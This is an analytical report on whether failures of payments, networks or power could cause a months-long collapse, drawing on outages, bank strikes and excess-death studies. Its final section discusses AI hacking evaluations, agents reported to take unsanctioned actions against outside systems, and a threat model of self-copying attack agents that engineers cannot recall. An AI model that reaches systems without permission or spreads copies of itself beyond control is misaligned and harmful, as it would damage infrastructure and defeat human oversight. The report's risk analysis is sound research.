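The Colonial Pipeline shutdown is the most direct evidence on whether a failure of commerce can stop infrastructure. In May 2021 criminals locked the company's office computers. The pipeline's controls still worked, but the company shut the pipeline down for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran dry. CNN reported that the company shut the pipeline down partly because it couldn't be sure of billing customers correctly. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that the aim was to keep the malicious software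 away from the controls. If CNN was right, a billing failure helped stop a fuel supply, but managers chose the shutdown and could have reversed it.

### Working on paper

Maersk handled nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping when NotPetya wiped its computers. Staff took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email, and labelled containers by hand. At some terminals lorries queued for miles because nobody knew what was in the containers. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that Maersk had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volume had dropped by only 20%. That is probably the most encouraging result in any of these cases.

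The recovery also depended on luck. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Andy Greenberg, 2018) reports that Maersk had about 150 copies of the data that controlled access to its network. The copies updated one another automatically, so NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Employees flew it to Britain.

Rogers' engineers also lacked an independent backup connection. They normally reached the network's equipment through the network itself, and many of their phones used it too, so the outage cut off the engineers trying to fix it. The company had to distribute SIM cards from rival networks.

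Working on paper goes best when someone remembers how to do it. After a ransomware attack on the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, retired workers came back to help run factories by hand because they knew how the work was done before computers. Their successors may never have learned. A lawyer for Marks & Spencer told British MPs in 2025 that firms should make sure they could operate with pen and paper. To do that, staff need practice, and firms need lists of customers, suppliers and prices printed before an attack.

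Some jobs can no longer be done on paper. A village shop can write down what it sells, but a warehouse with tens of thousands of products may store each pallet wherever its software finds space. Without the software, staff don't know where anything is and can only search the aisles, at a small fraction of the usual speed. Firms rarely publish how much of their normal volume they could handle by hand, so Maersk's 80% shouldn't serve as a general estimate.

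### Failures without an attacker

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The disruption was large for such a small share of machines because CrowdStrike was popular with big organisations that provided essential services.

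The bad update was easy to withdraw, but many crashed machines couldn't receive the corrected one. Someone had to restart each machine in a special mode and delete a file. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would have taken about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike said 97% were running again after six days, partly because so many firms had their own technicians and Microsoft quickly released a repair tool.

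Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 began when two automatic processes conflicted and deleted the internet address of a database service in Virginia. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed. Banks, payment apps and government websites went down, including some in Britain. The outage was a cascading failure inside Amazon and a common-cause failure for its customers. Engineers found the original fault within a few hours, but the problems it caused took most of the day to clear.

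These two accidents are better evidence than any deliberate attack in the table of how broad a failure can be, but they tell us less about how long one could last because nobody was trying to stop the repairs.

### What would change in a wider failure

Several findings should hold at a larger scale. A single cause could disable more than the 8.5 million machines affected in the CrowdStrike case, since nothing in that case suggests the number is an upper limit. Outages would also tend to last longer as they spread. If ten times as many machines needed repair by hand and the number of technicians stayed the same, the work would take about ten times as long, unless someone found a way to automate it. Spare parts and the few specialists who understand old equipment would also be in short supply.

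The reported costs are harder to scale up. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate, which makes it the costliest cyberattack on record. The $11.5 trillion loss in the earlier worked example is more than a thousand times larger. Multiplying the cost of a small outage to estimate a loss that large would be inaccurate for two reasons. Some of the revenue Marks & Spencer lost went to its rivals, so company losses overstate the harm to the economy when one chain fails. If every chain failed, shoppers would have no rival to buy from, so each additional failure would do more harm than the last.

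In a collapse of digital commerce, firms would also have less outside help. Every firm in the table could turn to unaffected competitors, regions, banks or repair companies. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers and the hospitals that relied on Change Healthcare needed loans, which lenders sent through payment systems that still worked. In a wider collapse, a government could promise the same billions but might have no quick way to deliver them. It could still order firms to supply one another on credit, but none of these cases shows whether that would work across a whole economy.

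Most of the attackers also had a reason to let their victims recover. Ransomware gangs want payment, and a firm that can never reopen has little reason to pay. NotPetya was purely destructive, but it struck once. The fridge attackers, or others copying them, came back after three weeks and found the same models still online. Maersk's ten-day rebuild would be a poor guide to how long recovery would take if an enemy kept returning while engineers were rebuilding.

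Case reports make the typical outage look worse than it is, because the thousands of outages that staff fix within hours never make the news. They also can't show how bad the worst outage could be, because they cover only what has already happened, and nobody could report on an event from which no one recovered. For example, a list of the worst cyberattacks compiled in May 2017 would have included nothing like NotPetya, which came a month later.

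The column for deaths is nearly empty, but it needs the most caution because some deaths may have gone unrecorded. During the Rogers outage some people couldn't reach emergency services, and one family in Ontario said this happened while a relative was dying, but nobody established that a working phone would have changed the outcome. The Synnovis death came to light because a London hospital reviewed the patient's care and found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed. Few of the other organisations had reason to do such a review, and a supermarket can't know what happened to a customer who went home without food. Finding any such deaths would require mortality records for a whole population and an estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

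## What happens to a population when payments, networks or power fail for weeks

Statisticians look for deaths that nobody linked to an outage by calculating excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths during the event − deaths expected for that place and season

The number of actual deaths usually comes from death certificates. Researchers estimate the expected number from earlier years, allowing for changes in things like temperature, flu and the age of the population. The method works badly for small effects because the number of deaths varies from week to week. In a city with about 1,000 deaths a week, chance alone will often move the count by 30 in either direction, so 10 extra deaths would be undetectable.

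Most of the useful estimates are for power cuts. They provide a benchmark for judging what happened when whole populations lost access to banks, cash or the internet.

### Deaths in power cuts

In August 2003, faults on power lines in Ohio and a bug in alarm software led to a blackout across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. Much of New York City had no electricity for about a day. There was no storm or war, so the effect of the power cut is easier than usual to isolate. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that deaths in the city rose by 28%, or about 90 extra deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the 90 people died of illness. Officials had blamed the blackout for only a handful of deaths. The death rate stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the victims weren't just people who would have died a few days later.

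The Texas blackouts of February 2021 are harder to interpret. Extreme cold froze gas wells and power stations, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, many of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people than expected died in the worst week (range 426 to 978). The state's count probably missed many deaths, since a doctor who certifies a heart attack may not know that the patient's bedroom was freezing. But some of the 700 would have died in such cold weather even with the heating on.

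On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, in most places for less than a day. News reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, including three members of a family in Galicia who had been using a generator indoors. That count includes only deaths that someone connected to the blackout, so it isn't comparable with the New York estimate. About 1,500 people die in the two countries on an ordinary day. A 28% rise for one day, as in New York, would have meant about 400 extra deaths, and reporters would have noticed very few of them.

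### Two death tolls for Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's electricity grid on 20 September 2017. The average household had no power for 84 of the next 102 days. The official count was 64 deaths, but two research teams estimated 2,975 and 4,645.

The lower estimate is from Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) at George Washington University, who used death records from September 2017 to February 2018. They adjusted for the departure of about 8% of the island's population. Fewer people would normally mean fewer deaths, so more of the recorded deaths count as excess. Without this adjustment, their estimate would have been 1,191.

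Kishore and colleagues (2018) visited 3,299 households and asked who had died by the end of 2017. Of the households' roughly 9,500 members, 38 had died after the hurricane, about 15 more than expected from the previous year's death rate. Each death in the sample added about 350 to the estimate for the island, so three more or fewer would have changed the total by about 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the island's excess deaths ran from 793 to 8,498.

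The estimate from Santos-Burgoa's team falls well inside the survey's interval, so the two don't contradict each other. The difference in dates can't explain the gap, because the survey estimated more deaths over a shorter period. Santos-Burgoa's team estimated 2,098 deaths up to the end of December. Their estimate is probably better, since they had records of nearly every death, but the survey gives more detail about causes. Families blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

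Neither figure measures the effect of losing electricity alone, because the hurricane also damaged homes, roads and clinics. The average household lost running water for 68 days and mobile phone coverage for 41. Maria therefore resembles a broad loss of infrastructure more than an ordinary power cut.

### Ireland without its main banks

The evidence on losing payments alone is much less alarming. A pay dispute closed Ireland's main banks, which held about 60% of the country's bank deposits, from 1 May to 17 November 1970. *Money in an Economy without Banks* (1978), by the economist Antoin Murphy, describes how people kept writing cheques even though the recipients couldn't pay them in until the banks reopened. Shops and employers accepted the cheques as promises to pay, and some passed from hand to hand like banknotes.

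*Money and Credit* (Krueger, 2018) explains that cheques also kept banknotes circulating. Shops took in more cash than they needed, while factories were short of it on payday. A factory would write a shop a cheque in exchange for notes and use them to pay its workers, who then spent them in the shops. According to the magazine Reason, 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops acted as substitutes for banks. Publicans suited the role because they knew which customers paid their debts. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes one near Dublin who held thousands of pounds in cheques but wasn't worried, because he dealt only with regulars.

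Ireland's industry confederation heard of no firm that had to stop production during the closure, and fewer than a tenth of the manufacturers in a central bank survey cut imports because of payment problems. But 60% of firms had to move staff from their normal work to deal with payments, according to Norman and Zimmerman. A builder who spent Wednesday to Friday each week looking for money to pay wages said that without the strike he would have employed 30 people instead of 10.

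Later writers disagree about what Murphy found. Norman and Zimmerman report that he saw no harm to retail sales, while Krueger reports significant falls in two months out of seven. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, describe a significant drop. Krueger's version is the most specific, and it suggests the effect was fairly small.

Horgan and her co-authors think the popular story of Ireland surviving without banks is too cheerful. They studied an earlier strike, which closed 829 of the 836 commercial bank branches for three months in 1966. Forecasters had expected the economy to grow by 3.5 to 3.8% that year, but it grew by 0.8%. Electricity production fell by 8.6% in May, the month the strike began. Many livestock markets stopped because buyers couldn't get cash or credit, and farm sales fell by 8% between the first and third quarters. However, British seamen and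 Irish paper workers also went on strike that year, so the bank closure may not account for the whole shortfall. Even if it does, the closure cost Ireland about 3% of a year's output, and none of these accounts describes people going hungry or without medicine.

Krueger doubts that the system of 1970 could have lasted much longer. When the banks reopened, a firm would be able to pay what it owed only if

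cheques received × (1 − share that bounce) + cash + savings + overdraft ≥ cheques written

The piles of cheques grow every week, while savings and overdraft limits stay the same. If a plumbing firm receives £100 in cheques and writes £100 in cheques each week, and 5% of those it receives are going to bounce, it will lose £5 a week. With £100 in the bank and no other cash or overdraft, it can cover those losses for only 20 weeks. A cautious firm would try to write fewer cheques than it received, but firms can't all do this, because every cheque one firm writes is a cheque somebody else receives. If they all tried, everyone's sales would fall.

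By the end of the dispute, some firms were close to that point. About 60% of retailers in the survey would have kept taking cheques only for a limited time or weren't sure how long they would have continued. Norman and Zimmerman put the uncleared cheques at more than £3 billion, while Krueger's figure is almost three times Ireland's annual output, or about £5 billion. After the banks reopened, bankruptcies and fraud rose, but there was no crash, partly because the banks let customers borrow to cover the cheques they had written. Bank lending to the private sector rose by about a fifth.

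### India without most of its cash

India had the opposite problem in November 2016, when cash became scarce but bank transfers and cards still worked. On the evening of 8 November, the prime minister announced that the two most valuable banknotes, which made up 86% of the currency by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. The government couldn't print replacements fast enough, so the amount of usable cash fell by 75% overnight and took months to recover.

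New notes reached some districts much sooner than others, largely by chance. In *Cash and the Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of the shortage. Official quarterly output figures don't directly measure India's informal businesses, which employ about four-fifths of its workers, so they used a household employment survey and satellite measurements of light at night. They estimated that output was about 4 percentage points lower in a district with a severe shortage than in one with a mild one.

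Added up across the country, the effects were a 3.3% fall in employment and a 12% fall in night light. Output usually changes by about 0.3% for every 1% change in night light, so a 12% fall corresponds to a 3.6% fall in output. The researchers concluded that economic activity was at least 3% lower in November and December than it would otherwise have been. The true loss could be larger, because people in badly supplied districts also bought less from well-supplied ones, which reduced the measured difference between them. The effect faded over the next few months.

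Activity fell much less than the supply of cash because people found other ways to pay. Between October and December, payments through phone wallets doubled and card payments in shops rose about sixfold. In a collapse of digital commerce, people would instead have to switch from cards and phones to cash, and cash machines might not work. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues think a national payments outage could cause substantial economic disruption in Sweden, where people already pay mostly electronically.

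Some Indians probably died because they had no valid money. The government let public hospitals, but not private ones, accept the old notes. The news site BOOM reported a spate of deaths linked to hospitals refusing the notes, including that of an infant in Noida, near Delhi. The Wire, another Indian news site, described people who collapsed in bank queues and others who killed themselves because they couldn't get cash. Opposition politicians claimed more than 100 deaths. But about 25,000 people die in India on an ordinary day, so some would have died in queues by coincidence. Records from 11 non-profit hospitals, mostly in the south, show no consistent rise in deaths or emergency visits. Sales at five hospital pharmacies did fall, so some patients may have gone without medicine.

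Infant deaths might point to a much larger toll. *Pauses and reversals of infant mortality decline in India* found that infant mortality was falling more slowly in much of the country and had risen in several poor states. According to Business Standard, the paper's national figures show that infant mortality fell by 4.8% a year between 2005 and 2016, but by only 2.9% in 2017 and 3.1% in 2018. If it had kept falling at the earlier pace, roughly 45,000 fewer babies would have died in those two years.

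However, this is weak evidence that the cash shortage killed infants. India publishes its infant mortality rate in whole numbers, so the change in 2017 was from 34 deaths per 1,000 births to 33, and rounding could explain much of the slowdown. The decline also stayed slow long after the new notes arrived. A lasting loss of income could have caused that, but so could many other changes in those years.

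### Iran without the internet

Iran cut off most of its people from the internet for 88 days in 2026 (Amjadi 2026, *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*). The shutdown lasted from 28 February to 26 May (Digital Impact Lab 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level for most of that time (EconoTimes 2026, *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown*).

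The blackout would be an ideal case to study if the United States and Israel had not gone to war with Iran on the day it began. The war could raise prices, interrupt food and medicine supplies and kill people whether or not the internet worked. Prices are an especially poor guide to the blackout's effects because inflation was already severe. The Levant Files' *Darkness and Defiance The Untold Reality Behind Iran’s Deadly Digital Blackout* (2026) describes an earlier blackout that the government imposed after soaring inflation set off nationwide protests.

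The damage to online business is easier to attribute to the shutdown. Iran's communications minister acknowledges in MTV Lebanon's *وزير الاتصالات الإيرانية* that the wartime restrictions caused direct losses and reduced revenue in the technology sector and the digital economy.

Any deaths caused by the shutdown would be hard to identify. About 8,000 people die in Iran in a normal week. If the shutdown had raised that by 5%, about 5,000 more people would have died over the 88 days, and researchers would need detailed records to separate them from the victims of the war.

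Iran also kept part of its digital commerce. It has spent years building a domestic network that can carry banking and government services when international links are down. Bitcoin activity, which needs some connection to the outside world, recovered from about 20% of its usual level to more than 75% during the shutdown. EconoTimes warns that this recovery can't show whether ordinary households could reach their accounts. A country that lost its domestic network too would probably suffer much more.

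A future shutdown could add the dangers of a blackout to those of losing the internet. According to Digital Impact Lab, Iran's deputy communications minister said in September that the state would have to cut off electricity in a crisis if satellite internet became widespread.

Two other cases provide a little evidence. In January 2019, a ship's anchor probably cut Tonga's only international internet cable, leaving its 100,000 people with very little internet for nearly two weeks. This disrupted the money transfers from relatives abroad that many families depend on. No war was affecting the death rate at the same time, but Tonga has only about a dozen deaths a week. Even a rise as steep as New York's, lasting for the whole outage, would have meant only six or seven extra deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

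The other case, in the Tigray region of northern Ethiopia, was far worse. During the war of 2020–22, about 6 million people there went for long periods without banks, phones, internet or mains electricity. Families couldn't withdraw their savings to buy food, and hospital staff went unpaid. Some researchers put civilian deaths in the hundreds of thousands. But soldiers also looted clinics and destroyed crops, and a blockade kept out food and medicine. The shutdown of payments must have made the famine worse, though nobody can say by how much.

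### Deaths per million people per week

The table puts these events on the same scale as far as the evidence allows. The rates are based on the whole population of each place, including people who didn't lose power.

| Event | What failed | Period | Excess deaths per million | Per million per week | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | Power | 2 days | 11 | About 40 | Scales two days up to a week |
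| Texas, 2021 | Power, in extreme cold | 1 week | 24 | 24 | Includes deaths from the cold itself |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18, death records | Power, water, phones and roads | 23 weeks | 900 | About 40 | Includes other hurricane damage |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, survey | Power, water, phones and roads | 15 weeks | 1,400 | About 95 (16 to 177) | Few deaths in the sample |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Power | Less than a day | Unknown | Unknown | News reports list only about eight deaths |
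| Ireland, 1970 | Main banks | 29 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | No excess-death study |
| India, 2017–18 | Most cash, for a few months from November 2016 | 2 years | 34, infants only | 0.3 | Blames the cash shortage for the whole slowdown |
| Iran, 2026 | Internet | 13 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | War at the same time |

Nobody seems to have estimated excess deaths in Ireland, but its death rate in 1970 was about 11 per 1,000 people, much the same as in the years around it, which rules out a very large toll. In a country of just under 3 million, 40 extra deaths per million people each week would have added up to about 3,300 during the closure, or roughly a tenth of the yearly total. A few hundred extra deaths could still be hidden in the normal variation.

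No study has shown that losing payments alone kills people on a large scale. The infant deaths in India are the best reason to think it might. Even if the cash shortage caused all of them, the weekly death rate would be less than a hundredth of the rates in New York and Puerto Rico.

Death rates from power cuts also give a rough idea of what infrastructure loss might do worldwide. At 40 extra deaths per million people each week, there would be between 8 and 9 million extra deaths in six months. That is fewer than the 27 million people the bombs would kill directly in the smallest simulated India–Pakistan war. At the death rate from the top of the survey's range for Puerto Rico, the total would be about 38 million.

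These totals could easily be too low for a worldwide failure. Puerto Rico received food, fuel, generators and doctors from outside, and many people could leave. If no region could help another, the death rate would probably rise as supplies ran out, instead of staying level for six months.

### What Ireland had in 1970

Ireland had several advantages that a country facing a collapse of digital commerce might lack. People expected the closure, so they withdrew extra cash and stocked up on cheque books. Smaller banks and the Post Office Savings Bank stayed open, and some firms used banks in Northern Ireland. Irish shops also accepted British pounds at face value, and Krueger cites an estimate that the amount in circulation rose from £5 million to about £40 million.

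Daily life also depended much less on banks and computers. About half of Irish households already received their income in cash. A shopkeeper could write down a sale and phone a wholesaler for more stock, and neither needed a computer network to find the goods in the warehouse. A collapse of digital commerce would stop payments and make it harder to find, order and deliver goods, so even a customer with perfect credit might have nothing to buy.

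Local trust would be harder to rely on in a city where most people buy food from large chains. It wasn't essential everywhere in 1970, though, since staff at Dunnes, one of Ireland's biggest chain stores, cashed cheques for people who were mostly strangers and had to judge each one. A modern supermarket could do something similar by checking identity cards and writing down what people owed, especially if the government promised to cover bad debts. But few shops have practised this, and few customers still carry a cheque book.

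Confidence in the banks mattered too. Irish people didn't know when the banks would reopen, but they had little doubt that their money would still be there. Norman and Zimmerman find it hard to imagine people accepting cheques so widely in a country on the brink of a financial crisis. A cyberattack could make people doubt even healthy banks if they feared that the attackers had altered or erased account records. The plumbing firm could then no longer count on its £100 of savings, and its suppliers might refuse its cheques in the first week.

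## Whether AI could cause a collapse that wide and that long

In 1970, Irish shops could wait for their banks to reopen partly because nobody was trying to keep the banks shut. For AI to cause a months-long collapse of digital commerce, systems in many countries would have to fail within a few days of each other, and something would then have to stop engineers from repairing them. This might happen in four ways.

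| Route | What must go wrong at once | What must stop repair |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or states attack with AI | Attackers use flaws in widely shared software against many countries within days | Lost backups, broken equipment, or new attacks that come faster than firms can rebuild |
| AI agents act without authorisation | Agents enter and damage systems that nobody told them to touch | Copies of the agents survive on machines that nobody checks |
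| AI finds a weakness in the cryptography behind payments | Attackers can forge or read banks' messages before the banks change their methods | Old devices can't use a new method, or nobody trusts the replacement |
| Customers abandon software | Many firms lose confidence in the same products together | No safer product exists |

Deliberate attack has the most evidence, because AI companies and governments test how well new models can hack.

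### What AI systems can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that range matters more for a collapse than the number of flaws. A firm can protect itself from a single flaw by running different systems side by side, but this helps much less against an attacker who knows of flaws in all of them.

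The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

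AISI also tracks how long a hacking task the best models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later report by the security company Irregular, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

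These results do not show that AI can bring down the banks. AISI's company network had about 20 machines, and the model started with access to it. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk in September 2026 that models could now carry out every stage of an attack, but not stealthily. Such an attack is more likely to be caught at a large bank, where staff watch for intruders all night, than at a regional hospital group, which may have two IT workers, one of whom has learned some security.

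A company can watch for misuse of a closed model and cut off users, but it can't do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run in private. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

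Open models are only months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. That is consistent with a short lag, because if the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, a model six and a half months behind can manage tasks only about 40% as long.

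At that lag, open models would match today's best closed ones by about the middle of 2027. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare. Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users. Because of the lag, defenders have about six months to find and fix flaws before many more attackers can find them.

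### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Six months is a short time for the people who maintain open-source software, the free shared code inside many commercial products. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and found that about 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

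The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

Three months later the totals still didn't match. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had announced 26,153 findings by then, but most had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. Of the roughly 2,500 that had, maintainers had fixed 8% by the ledger's count or 17% by the dashboard's. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also found that the model's severity ratings were too high. Among flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The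 danger is therefore smaller than the headline totals suggest, but repair is still slow.

Companies fix flaws much faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its public models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But Mozilla has a paid security team and can send updates straight to its users, which few makers of tills or warehouse scanners can match.

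Even a finished fix protects only the people who install it. Anthropic and Epoch AI have both found that AI can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Anthropic advises installing updates sooner and spending less time testing them. That makes sense against an attacker, but hurried testing makes another accident like CrowdStrike's more likely.

AI is probably widening the gap between well-defended and badly defended systems. Card networks, big banks and cloud companies can use the best models on their own code. A wholesaler with ten-year-old warehouse software may have no supplier left to fix it, a problem many French supermarkets had with their refrigeration controllers. To cause a collapse, an attacker would have to break into the well-defended central systems or an enormous number of the weak ones.

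### Attack against defence

Robin Hanson predicts years of less usable software, which is one of the milder warnings, and thinks attackers will have the advantage for some time. He argues on Overcoming Bias that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but most companies were in too much of a hurry to do it. Finding and exploiting each security hole took a lot of skilled work, which protected these companies. AI removes that protection, and security experts told Hanson that holes are much easier to exploit than to patch. AI could help rewrite the software, but it has few large examples of secure code to learn from.

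Saxe thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far. Defenders have used it to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while most attackers still trick people into giving them access or use flaws that are already public. He gives two reasons why defenders might stay ahead. A software company can search its code with AI before releasing it, so it has a chance to find flaws before attackers do. AI can also watch a whole network for intruders, a job that now depends on small human teams who can follow up only some of the alarms.

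Part of this disagreement is about timing. Hanson is describing the world's existing software, most of which nobody has rewritten, and the open-source backlog supports him. Saxe is describing the software where defenders have put their effort. The Firefox figures support him, though he concedes that defenders will be slow to adopt the new tools. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. He examined how AI would change each one and concluded that the subject was too varied for a single answer.

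Even if attackers keep the advantage in software, they may not be able to do lasting physical harm. Saxe's example is a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid, apparently the one in December 2015. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within six hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. Staff were still working this way more than two months later because the attackers had damaged the remote controls so badly.

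An attack on Kyiv a year later cut power for about an hour. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, its hackers kept trying to cause blackouts, and at least one attack that October cut power during a wave of missile strikes. But missiles did nearly all the serious damage to the grid. Russia had skilled hackers and, by then, no reason to hold back, so this is good evidence that destroying a country's power supply by hacking alone was very difficult before AI agents.

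It is weaker evidence about the future. Saxe himself asks what would happen if attackers did the same thing in a hundred places at once, during an invasion, with AI agents doing work that used to need scarce experts. He thinks there is a substantial chance that such weapons could affect the course of a war. Other places may also lack a manual backup. Wired reported in 2016 that many American grid control systems had none.

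Ukraine's experience is also more reassuring about electricity than about digital commerce, because engineers can close switches by hand but nobody can approve ten million card payments that way. Manual control protects most against infrastructure loss, which could kill the most people, and much less against a failure of payments and ordering. A collapse of digital commerce therefore seems easier to cause than infrastructure loss, but it would be less deadly.

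### Agents that nobody can recall

Saxe recounts that in 2026, AI models still in training reached outside systems without permission, and agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. He thinks well-known precautions would have prevented the training incidents, and he worries far more about people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

Dubber and Lazar worry about a weapon its owner can't call back. They imagine armed forces building AI agents that plan and carry out whole cyberattacks by themselves. In 2025 they argued that AI tools could already handle almost every stage of an attack separately, and mainly lacked a reliable planner to connect the stages. AISI's later tests suggest this gap has narrowed, at least on small networks with no defenders.

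According to Dubber and Lazar, governments have two reasons to build such agents. A government could use one to pressure a rival by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the country's leadership, which would appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. If several countries race to build these agents, one may deploy an agent before testing it properly.

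The argument that this could become a global catastrophe depends on the AI's ability to copy itself. An out-of-control robot tank soon needs fuel and ammunition, but a program could leave copies of itself in many countries, and engineers would have to find and delete every one. Dubber and Lazar think this might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecoms networks.

They answer three objections:

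- Autonomous agents may be too unreliable to do much damage. Dubber and Lazar reply that WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that couldn't adapt at all, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017.
- A large AI model may be too big to hide. They point to thefts in which hackers copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies before anyone noticed.
- Governments could ban such weapons. Dubber and Lazar answer that the weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that inspectors would struggle to check whether a country had any.

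The 2017 examples are good evidence that a collapse could be wide, but weaker evidence that it could be long, because Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days. A hidden copy of the agent does no harm until it acts, and acting may help engineers find it. The agent would also be attacking the electricity, powerful chips and working network it needs to run. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread over distant computers would run slowly, though they expect engineers to solve that within a few years. Their argument makes repeated outages over a long period seem possible, but gives much less reason to expect one continuous outage.

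### A weakness in the cryptography

Payments rely on cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. If a bank couldn't tell real instructions from forged ones, it might have to stop accepting any, even if its computers were working. A break in a widely used cryptographic method would be a common-cause failure, affecting even companies that share no supplier.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results from the AI model Mythos Preview. One was a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The other was a weakness in HAWK, a proposed way of signing messages that was meant to resist future quantum computers. Neither affected any system in use. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the weakness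 in about 60 hours. The weakness cut the work needed to recover a secret key in HAWK's smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. In October, Birch judged that AI had made some progress against cryptography, "but not yet where it matters most".

That judgment was out of date within seven weeks, because in early December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the weaknesses affects elliptic curve cryptography, which secures web browsing, messages and banking apps. Anthropic had known about it since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November. *OpenAI and Anthropic discover cryptographic flaw with AI*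 (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency recommended moving immediately to post-quantum methods, which rely on different mathematics, and that the two companies are restricting access to their results.

This makes the cryptography route much more plausible than it was in the summer. But to cause a collapse, attackers would have to find the weakness themselves and make the attack cheap enough to use widely, both before banks switched. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the attack's cost. OpenAI reproduced the result within weeks, so the secret may not last long.

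Some of the protection banks would need is already in place. Major browsers use a post-quantum method to encrypt much of their traffic, although most websites still prove their identity with older methods. Chip cards usually authorise payments using a secret key shared with the bank, and a weakness in elliptic curves doesn't break that. Old equipment with elliptic-curve cryptography built in, such as some payment terminals, would take the longest to fix because someone might have to replace each device.

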